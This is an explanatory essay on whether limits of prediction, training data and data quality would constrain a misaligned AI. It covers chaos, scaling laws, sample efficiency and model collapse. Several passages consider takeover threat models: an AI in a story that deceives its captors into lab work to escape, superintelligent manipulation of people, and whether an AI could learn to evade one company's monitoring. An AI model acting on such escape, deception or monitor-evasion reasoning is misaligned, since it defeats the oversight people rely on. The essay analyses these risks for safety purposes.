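In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts works through a simpler case. A ball bounces between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, that stand 5 centimetres apart. If the ball strikes a disk slightly off target, it rebounds at a different angle, and the error grows at least fivefold on the way to the next disk. An initial error the width of an atom therefore reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, enough to miss a disk. Measuring to a thousandth of a millimetre, 10,000 times coarser, would still be enough to predict about six bounces.

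The weather may have an even lower ceiling than the formula suggests, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. Tim Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, explains this in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024). Suppose forecasters can see seven days ahead, and then halve the size of the smallest features in their model. If errors at the new scale grow twice as fast, the forecast gains only three and a half days. The next halving gains half as much again, and so on:

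$$7 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}$$

On this account, no finite improvement in measurement would extend weather forecasts beyond two weeks. When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion impose such a limit.

Researchers once estimated that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10<sup>30</sup> years of data, because they assumed forecasters would need a past day whose weather closely matched today's. AI models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many measures. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to what the training data leave out. The records smooth over small, fast motions, so the models learn how those motions affect large weather systems without picking up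 their rapidly growing errors. In the researchers' tests, a version of the Pangu-Weather model that advances in 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for a version that advances in one-hour steps.

The old estimate was far off because it assumed a poor way of using the data. This should make people cautious about claiming that an AI has too little data for a task, but it doesn't show that there is no limit. These models forecast only large-scale weather, and their forecasts stop being useful after about nine days.

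*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) is a more direct challenge. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions for another AI model, GraphCast, until its forecasts matched what had actually happened, and found some skill as far as 33 days ahead. They could do this only because they already knew the outcome. The adjustments cut GraphCast's error at ten days by 86%, but the same starting conditions cut Pangu-Weather's error by 21% at best, so a good part of the gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. These AI models also lack the explosive growth of small errors that Palmer describes, which makes them a doubtful guide to how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted.

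Many useful predictions also remain possible in chaotic systems. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next July, but July will probably be warmer than January. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, because even a superintelligence couldn't always predict their responses. This unpredictability would protect against a plan that needs one person to behave in an exact way months from now, but not against mass fraud.

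### Steering what cannot be forecast

Heninger observes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that reliably returns it. He takes this as evidence of a limit on skill, but LessWrong readers drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the players score highly because they control the ball and so don't need to predict a long series of bounces.

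Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann declared, "All unstable processes, we shall control." The physicist Freeman Dyson later called this a mistake, arguing that a small push to a chaotic system only produces a different chaotic motion. But in 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke worked out how to control chaotic systems with small pushes, and experiments soon confirmed their method (Dubé and Després, *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, 2000).

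The method exploits the fact that a chaotic system keeps passing close to states that would repeat for ever if nothing disturbed them. A controller waits until the system comes near one of these states and then nudges it back at each step. If δx is the distance from the target, the required nudge is

$$\delta p = -\frac{U}{V}\,\delta x$$

where U is how much an error now affects the next step, and V is how much the nudge does.

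A standard example is a simple model of an animal population that outgrows its food supply, in which the next value of x is 3.9x(1 − x). Left alone, x jumps about chaotically, and an error of 0.001 in measuring it ruins a forecast after about a dozen steps. One value, about 0.744, would repeat forever if x landed on it exactly. If x is at 0.749, it would next move to 0.733, twice as far from 0.744, but a controller can bring it within about 0.001 of 0.744 by briefly raising the 3.9 to 3.95. By correcting x at every step, the controller can hold it there indefinitely without forecasting more than one step ahead.

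This also works in much more complicated simulations. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) gave a controller imperfect one-hour forecasts of a simulated storm. Every hour, the controller chose where to remove some water vapour near the sea surface, mostly about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre. The storm weakened in five of the six experiments, all except the one that restricted the interventions most severely. The areas treated at any one time could be smaller than 1,000 square kilometres, whereas an earlier proposal to cool the ocean needed about 100,000.

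Steering in the simulation also required detailed data and large interventions. The controller received accurate readings of wind, temperature and humidity every 10 kilometres, updated hourly for days. Its interventions amounted to cutting evaporation by 25 to 50% in places that kept changing. Sawada and colleagues do not claim that anyone could do this to a real storm.

Steering therefore makes power less dependent on long-range prediction, but it requires constant new measurements and the ability to keep acting on them. This, like making many low-effort attempts, is far easier inside a computer network than in a laboratory. People, unlike storms and pinballs, can also resist being steered.

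### Starting with more than three frames

titotal readily admits that no real AI would be as badly informed as the one in the thought experiment. A language model trained on public text has already seen the equations of general relativity, the measurements of Mercury's orbit and the arguments that persuaded physicists. It has no need to deduce any of this from an apple.

In *That Alien Message*, humanity needs more than the grids to escape. The aliens first give it access to their internet, where it reads their physics papers and learns more from their experiments than they had. It then deceives one of them into doing laboratory work. The story assumes access to other people's data and physical labor, an assumption that the third and fourth premises of the argument deny.

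The thought experiment also concerns an ideal reasoner, so it provides little evidence about how close real systems come to one. Researchers can study that by measuring how much data models need to learn a skill, or by training models only on texts that predate relativity and testing whether they can rediscover it. Whether an AI could infer the facts missing from a harmful plan depends largely on whether those facts have left any trace in what people have recorded.

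## How capability grows with the amount of data

The argument's second premise is that more thinking about the same evidence eventually adds little. Researchers can test this on language models by using more computing power to train on the same text. They can also measure how much a model gains from extra text.

Researchers usually measure the gain from more data as a fall in loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model gave the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over many tokens. A model with a loss of 2 is about as unsure of the next token as someone guessing among seven equally likely options.

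### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a simple formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what people write. The fitted value was 1.69.
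- N is the number of parameters. A (406.4) and a (0.34) set how much loss comes from the model being too small, and how quickly this shrinks as the model grows.
- D is the number of training tokens, each seen once. B (410.7) and b (0.28) do the same for the loss that comes from having too little text.

The returns diminish steeply. With b at 0.28, halving the part of the loss that comes from limited text takes about 12 times as much text. But in the formula, adding text always lowers the loss.

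The formula's popular name comes from Chinchilla, a model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions. Earlier research had recommended spending most extra computing power on larger models, but they concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as an earlier model called Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much text, using the same amount of computing power. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher.

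Later researchers corrected the constants and then questioned the formula itself. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered about 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The 2022 constants fitted these results badly, partly because the original team's fitting software had stopped too early. The new fit gives 0.3478 for a and 0.3658 for b, so halving the data term takes just under seven times as much text. The new constants also imply that a model should have about 20 training tokens per parameter, which matches Chinchilla itself, whereas the old ones implied about 70.

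The formula also adds the effects of size and text separately, which implies that extra text lowers the loss of a small model exactly as much as that of a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this is wrong, and that increasing both together helps more than the formula predicts. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power k:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}\right)^k$$

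Prediction errors fell by a factor of 1.5 to 3 with k at roughly 0.3 to 0.45 on the main sets of training runs. The old formula was least accurate for models with far too little or far too much text for their size.

### What an infinitely large model would save

According to the Chinchilla formula, a developer who is short of text can make up for it with a bigger model only up to a point.

Training costs about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget a developer who doubles the model has to halve the text. At the best balance, a 1% larger model and 1% more text would lower the loss equally, which means that

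$$\frac{aA}{N^a} = \frac{bB}{D^b}$$

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + b/a) × B/D<sup>b</sup>. An infinitely large model has no size term. It can reach the same loss with less text, D<sub>∞</sub>, because its data term can grow to fill the space:

$$\frac{B}{D_\infty^b} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D_\infty} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

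With the original constants, this is 1.82 raised to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. The result doesn't depend on the size of the original budget. The formula from Videau and colleagues has the same balance condition, so the same calculation applies. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) provides another set of constants from its own single-pass training runs.

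| Source of the constants | a | b | Text saved by infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |
| Videau and colleagues, on other researchers' training runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, on their own training runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

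A larger model can make up for having less data, but only up to a point. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI's constants for the scaling law imply that even an infinitely large model would need about 200 billion to predict text equally well.

This is a long extrapolation from models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters. The constants also describe models that saw each token once and were trained with methods chosen to use computing power efficiently, so they are little help in predicting what a different method could learn from the same text.

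### The comparison with people

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used this calculation in an essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which argues that AI systems learn far less efficiently than people. At about 2,000 words an hour, a person hears or reads around 200 million words by adulthood. Patel says frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls this close to a million-fold difference. Microsoft AI's model trained on 30 trillion tokens, which gives a ratio of about 110,000, so a million is a high estimate, though the gap is huge on either figure.

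Models also learn inefficiently after pretraining. According to Patel, each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers and marking guides and explain their reasoning. Data companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or draft realistic securities filings. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. Similarly, a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Even if the teenager's 16 earlier years of life all count as training, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

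Patel concludes that AI's recent progress comes mostly from more and better data, rather than from models learning more from each example. He notes that openly available models trail the best private ones by only about four months. Competitors can collect data by questioning a public model, but they cannot copy its maker's training methods that way. The four-month gap is weaker evidence than the word counts, since published research and staff who change employers could also help competitors catch up.

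One objection is that evolution has already trained the human brain over hundreds of millions of years. Patel replies that the genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, is too small to hold the result, since a frontier model takes up terabytes. Three billion DNA letters at two bits each come to only 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings and goals for learning. But this could still explain a lot, because good starting assumptions can replace a great deal of evidence and may take very few bits to write down.

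His better reply is about skills learned later in life. An educated adult doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but by his account a pretrained model still needs something like that, even after training on trillions of tokens.

People also learn from sight, sound and touch. A child's eyes send the brain roughly 12 million bits a second, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits by the age of 12. This is about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text, at four bits a token. Patel replies that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as everyone else, and that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. The writer Gwern Branwen adds, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, that most sensory input is repetitive. Someone sitting in a room staring at a screen receives a lot of bits but learns little from them.

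The last objection is that much larger models might learn as efficiently as people do. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts frontier models at around 5 trillion parameters, so models are much smaller than brains if a synapse is worth roughly one parameter. He uses the Chinchilla calculation to argue that size explains only a factor of about ten. Dividing the 110,000-fold gap by ten still leaves a gap of 11,000-fold, so he infers that people are on a different scaling curve.

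His arithmetic holds up, and the newer fits mostly give a smaller saving than his. But the calculation shows only that size alone won't close the gap under the usual training methods. It doesn't rule out methods that need less text, which developers have had little reason to look for because for years they could collect more of it.

### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

Much of the gap may come from comparing a person who already knows a lot with a network that starts from nothing. Dubey and colleagues tested this in 2018 by disguising the ladders, keys and monsters in a simple platform game, so that players could not use what they already knew about them. Players typically finished the original game in under two minutes, but a version that combined the main disguises took them more than 20 minutes, and many resorted to memorising moves. Most of the disguises had little effect on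 a computer program that had never relied on such knowledge.

Models learn quickly once they have relevant background. A large language model can often copy a new notation from a single example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. This learning happens in the context window and takes a few thousand tokens at most. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists several like-for-like comparisons in which networks learn about as efficiently as people or animals. In one, models learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a book about it. In another, researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with that of a network.

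Some game-playing programs have also become much more data-efficient by learning a model of the game and practising inside it. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, had the equivalent of about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games and beat the human benchmark on 15 of them. It did very badly on some of the others, especially games that require long exploration before any reward. It reduced the experience it needed by doing far more computing per hour of play than simpler programs do.

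These examples explain a good part of the gap in pretraining, but they don't fully answer Patel's point about later skills. If reading a manual were enough, AI companies would not need to pay hundreds of experts to demonstrate a single kind of office work. Learning in context is temporary and works best on material that resembles what the model already knows. Branwen, who gives the like-for-like comparisons, still considers the overall difference unexplained. He suggests training enormous models on small, varied text collections, which would be closer to how the brain seems to work, though he calls this speculative.

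### How much text is left

Developers may soon have to use text more efficiently anyway. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and some repeated use, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest disclosed training sets, at about 40 trillion tokens, are roughly an eighth of the central estimate.

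The computing power that developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by only 3%, according to figures cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). If developers keep model size and text in balance, fourfold computing power means twice the text each year, so they reach the factor of eight in three years. Many companies use text faster than this because, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains, a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run.

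The best text runs short first. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that developers already train on it more than once. In 2022, for example, Chinchilla's training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

These estimates measure the quantity of public text and do not count private records or text that AI systems write themselves. A shortage of public text would slow the general improvement that comes from training on more of it, but it would not remove what models have already learned.

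### More computing on the same text

Kim and colleagues tested the second premise almost directly. They gave their models only 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as the person in Patel's comparison has encountered by adulthood. They then estimated how well a model could predict new text if computing power were unlimited.

With the usual training method, extra passes over the text and larger models both eventually made predictions worse, because the models memorised accidental details. The best loss was 3.75, equivalent to choosing between about 43 equally likely tokens. With up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which discourages large parameter values, loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered that limit to 3.17, or about 24 equally likely tokens.

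The usual method would have needed 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. That figure assumes infinitely many models of infinite size, but five real models with 1.4 billion parameters each, used together, matched the usual method with 3.75 times as much text. One small model trained to imitate eight kept 83% of the benefit.

The saving in data was larger for a model that already had general pretraining. Kim and colleagues took a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters and trained eight versions of it on the same 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text. Combined, the eight versions averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single version trained in the ordinary way on the whole collection averaged 39.2%.

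Repeating text during training is the simplest way to apply more computing power to it. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that tokens in a second pass are worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh ones. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average worth of repeated tokens falls to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes, compared with about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. With 500 million distinct tokens, the paper's fitted curves put the best result at 5.3 passes with a model of 164 million parameters. Beyond that, more computing made the models' predictions worse.

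Kim and colleagues avoided this decline by changing the training method as the models grew, whereas Chai and Xiong kept one method throughout. The point at which extra computing starts to hurt performance therefore depends partly on the training method. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, gained a little more by also training models on copies of each passage with random tokens hidden. They estimate that adding this to strong weight decay helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

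In all of this work, the gains are still limited. Qin and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off both when they repeated text and when they had another model paraphrase it. By their formula, a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter can gain at most the equivalent of four extra copies of its text from repetition. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the limit is about one and a half copies, although that model is much larger than any they tested. Qin and colleagues also find that repeated tokens lose value as the supply of fresh text per parameter rises, while Chai and Xiong find the opposite and attribute the difference to how the earlier team inferred the values.

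The second premise therefore holds in a moderate form. More computing on the same text helps as much as having several times as much text, but then the gains level off. With unlimited text, the curves fitted by Kim and colleagues approach a loss of about 1.9, equivalent to choosing among roughly seven equally likely tokens. With 200 million tokens of text and unlimited computing, they level off at the equivalent of 24 equally likely tokens. But the largest model in any of these experiments had 3 billion parameters, and these limits apply to known training methods. The human brain suggests that better methods are possible.

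### Strong where data is thick, weak where it is thin

A model that needs many examples to learn something will be good at things people have recorded often and unreliable at things they have recorded rarely. Loss doesn't show this difference because it is an average. It would still fall if a model became much better at predicting news articles and computer code but learned nothing about a procedure that appears in two documents.

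For common tasks, learning inefficiently from data makes training more expensive but hardly limits what a model can do. Patel imagines a person who has to read every public project on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, because they could work on only one project at a time. An AI developer, however, pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A misaligned AI would have the same advantage, since programming, persuasive writing and routine office work are all well represented in its training data, and every copy would have these skills from the start.

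The protection is greater for rare skills. Suppose a plan depends on a laboratory technique that few people have described in detail. If the system needed hundreds of expert demonstrations to learn it, someone would have to recruit the experts and collect their work, which would take time and leave traces. If the system tried to learn by practice instead, it would need many attempts, and people might notice the failures. The same applies to evading the monitoring at one particular company, since there may be no examples of it.

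Low sample efficiency in training offers much less protection when the model lacks only a fact that it can look up. A document that appears once in a training set may teach the model little, but the same document in the context window can supply the fact.

Models' poor sample efficiency may not be permanent. Patel described the AI companies' plan as automating AI research and then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He left open whether that would work, though by November 2026 he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. If the plan succeeds, models could learn rare skills from a handful of examples instead of the hundreds of demonstrations that now make such learning slow and visible.

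## What data quality does to capability

Part of the argument's third premise is that the data an AI can get is too poor to use. Public text does contain a lot of typing errors, bad advice, myths and spam. A model that learns by predicting such text might end up no more reliable than the people who wrote it. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* takes roughly this view, arguing that models do well on tasks with good training data and tend to fail on new ones.

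### Measuring the quality of text

Nobody can read and grade trillions of words, so researchers judge text by training identical models on different selections of it and comparing their test scores. *DataComp-LM* (2024) set up a standard version of this experiment, in which researchers compete to choose the best text. It provides 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with 53 tests and training recipes for models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters. The project's own selection kept less than 2% of the archive.

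In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token collection, from the same archive. They then had an AI model score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small program to imitate its scores, and kept only pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. They trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either the full or the filtered collection. Training on the filtered text raised the score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the score there rose from 8 points above chance to 12.

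However, the model trained on educational text was worse at predicting ordinary web pages and social media, and the filter had reduced coverage of business, law and entertainment. "Quality" here means usefulness for a particular set of tests, so a filter that favours textbook prose may discard a forum thread explaining why a machine keeps jamming.

Intuitions about data quality can also be wrong. Penedo and colleagues expected that removing every page that also appeared in another snapshot of the web would help. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that survived was worse than the 90% they removed, because the unique pages were full of advertisements and lists of keywords.

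Another early result came from Microsoft. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 6 billion tokens of carefully chosen web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, on the first attempt. But GPT-3.5 had learned from far more text, so phi-1 indirectly benefited from a much larger collection. A follow-up, *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), included a version trained only on filtered web text, which outperformed a model of similar size trained on the full collection while using just 15% of that text.

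More recent gains vary considerably. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation firm DatologyAI, a model with 8 billion parameters needed 23.2 billion tokens of a mixture that included synthetic data to match its score after 180 billion tokens of an older web collection, a 7.7-fold saving. Against a strong rival collection, the saving was 2.7-fold. *CuraWeb* (2026) beat the DataComp-LM selection by 1.82 percentage points after 200 billion tokens and by 1.95 points after a trillion, so the advantage did not shrink with more training. Selection also helps in later training. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that a stricter filter removed 37.5% of the worked examples and raised the average score on six tests from 67.98 to 68.83, although the score on one mathematics test fell by 2.2 points.

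*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines a common type of data-quality filter, which learns to tell ordinary web pages from a small set of excellent documents and keeps the pages most like the excellent ones. Models trained on the pages it keeps can outperform models trained on the excellent documents, even when there are enough of those to train on. The filter seems to work mainly by discarding the worst material.

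### When the best filter is no filter

In most of these experiments, researchers had more text than they had the computing power to train on. The result reverses when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. The researchers trained models of several sizes on each, with many passes over the text, and measured how well the models predicted three cleaner collections. The smallest models did better with most of the filters. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered versions.

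Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added junk to the training data. Documents made of random strings did little harm to large models. Extra web pages with their words in random order even helped, including when there was twice as much scrambled text as real text. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", so a large enough model can learn something from it.

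The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the experiment's results partly reflect the amount of text as well as its quality. For the whole archive, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would start to give better results than one standard filter at about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run they cite. Filtering will therefore keep saving money for some time, but noisy text doesn't seem to limit a large model to a low level of capability.

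They make an exception for falsehoods that look like good text. If the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France appears often enough in the training data, a model will learn it. To see how common such errors are, they had an AI model check web pages against exam questions. In astronomy, biology and medical genetics, 12 to 16 times as many pages supported the right answer as contradicted it. Many people write carefully about these subjects, so the ratio could be much worse for obscure or commercially sensitive ones.

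### How much of AI's progress is better data

Each year, developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of capability, a trend usually called "algorithmic progress". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates that the computing power needed halves every six to eight months. But developers also improved their training text over the same period, and the estimates do not separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data has mattered far more than most changes to model design, and that even reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends heavily on good sets of tasks.

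*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while switching recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

If the two gains multiplied, upgrading both would give a 44-fold saving. The measured saving was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, so the split between data and recipes is only approximate. The runs were also about 50 million times smaller than the largest run that Mohri and colleagues cite. Small models have little spare capacity and gain most from clean text. The essay also suggests that newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a small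 experiment cannot measure.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead attributes 72% of the efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to replacing older networks called LSTMs with the transformers that language models now use. It attributes most of the rest to Chinchilla's better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both gains grow with the size of the training run, so developers who only spent more on training would have appeared to be inventing better algorithms. The paper did not study improvements in data.

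Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that this account extrapolates across five orders of magnitude from small experiments. Epoch AI concludes that data and scale both matter, and doubts that either explains everything. Its best guess is that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, but the range is 2-fold to 50-fold, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. It considers better data the more likely reason that models improved over the previous year, when training runs grew little.

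The kind of data improvement matters more to the question of what limits a misaligned AI than the percentage of progress attributed to data. Most of the text collections in the experiment on Patel's website are selections from the same web archive. Developers got better at finding the useful parts of public text, which made models learn faster but added few facts that were not already public. A large share of progress attributed to data therefore isn't evidence that missing information was holding models back.

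### Better than any of its teachers

Chess players have ratings, so chess can directly test whether a model can surpass its sources. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) drew on about a billion games from the website Lichess to train small language models to predict the next move. The models saw only the written moves and the result, not the board or the rules. One model trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000, and another on games between players rated up to 1,300. Both played at about 1,500. On this scale, a player rated 450 above an opponent can expect to score about 93% of the available points.

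The models surpassed the players in their training data only when the researchers lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. At the normal setting, a model plays each move about as often as the players did, including blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact imitator of this kind cannot beat its best source, assuming that every source is equally likely to supply an example. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. This works like a vote among thousands of players. Weak players often find the good move, and their mistakes vary when they miss it, so the good move tends to get the most votes.

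A small calculation shows the strength of the effect. Suppose three sources each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

With 101 such sources, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a question has many possible answers, the most common answer can be right even when each source is usually wrong. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a world of fictional facts and 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only 20% of the facts right. A model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

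Abreu and colleagues also found that a model can learn each subject from the experts who know it best. Trained models were nearly perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own subjects. The web is more like this than like a simple vote, since lawyers write more about law than plumbers do.

A third chess model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in these players' moves. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated one in the same way. Stronger play requires ideas that nobody in the group has, and averaging cannot supply them. Zhang and colleagues say their result is no evidence that a model could devise solutions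 beyond a human expert.

### When the sources share an error

Voting fails when sources make the same mistake. Suppose each source is still right 60% of the time overall, but a quarter of the questions involve a popular misconception. On those questions each source is right only 15% of the time, and on the rest it is right 75% of the time. With enough sources, the majority gets every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 75%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves in general that, as more voters are added, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which shared causes make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. It also shows that if every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.1, a group of any size is worth at most ten independent voters.

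Pretraining shows a similar weakness. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that just copied its data would give the correct solution half the probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59% when the errors were random, but 49% when the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, though they slightly favoured correct solutions over those based on a different kind of false rule. When solutions based on the false rule outnumbered correct ones by four to one, the models favoured the false solution in 90% of comparisons.

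The preference for truth over random error is modest here. Krestnikov claimed a larger effect in an earlier draft, before finding that the usual way of scoring such tests exaggerated it three- to fourfold. The models are also far smaller than commercial ones, which get many of their best skills from later training.

The style of a text also affects what models learn from it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, gave pretrained models documents that contradicted one another. The models learned more readily from formal text with few spelling errors, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. Text with these features usually agrees with the majority of the data, and Li and colleagues could create new preferences by changing which features went with agreement. A preference for formal text would help a model discount a careless rumour, but would mislead it when a respected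 textbook is wrong.

Developers can correct some popular myths after pretraining, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes, but usually only where people already know the right answer. Consulting other models is also of limited help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model got the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer in 87% of cases on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so this problem may not disappear as models improve.

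### Training on a model's own output

Quality can also decline from one model to the next. When each new model trains only on text from the previous one, successive models gradually lose information about the original data, and their output becomes uniform and often meaningless. Shumailov and colleagues described this process, known as model collapse, in 2024, and *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) summarises it.

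When models train on the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 describes some technique, and each new model learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. Even if every model reproduced the frequencies perfectly, the first batch would have a 37% chance (0.999<sup>1,000</sup>) of omitting the technique, and no later model in the chain could then recover it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple statistical model if synthetic data replaces all real data, but that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

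Developers have no reason to throw away the original text. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites several 2024 studies as showing that a model can avoid collapse if developers keep the old data and add to it, or regularly mix in new real data. If developers keep adding synthetic text to a fixed amount of human text, the human share falls towards zero. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that collapse is not inevitable even then.

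Keeping the real data doesn't always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it is enough for well-behaved statistical models, but constructs others that collapse anyway. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Part of the disagreement is over whether "collapse" means that a model stops improving or that it gets worse with each generation. BeyondWeb's results also suggest that the strictest warnings don't apply to carefully made synthetic data.

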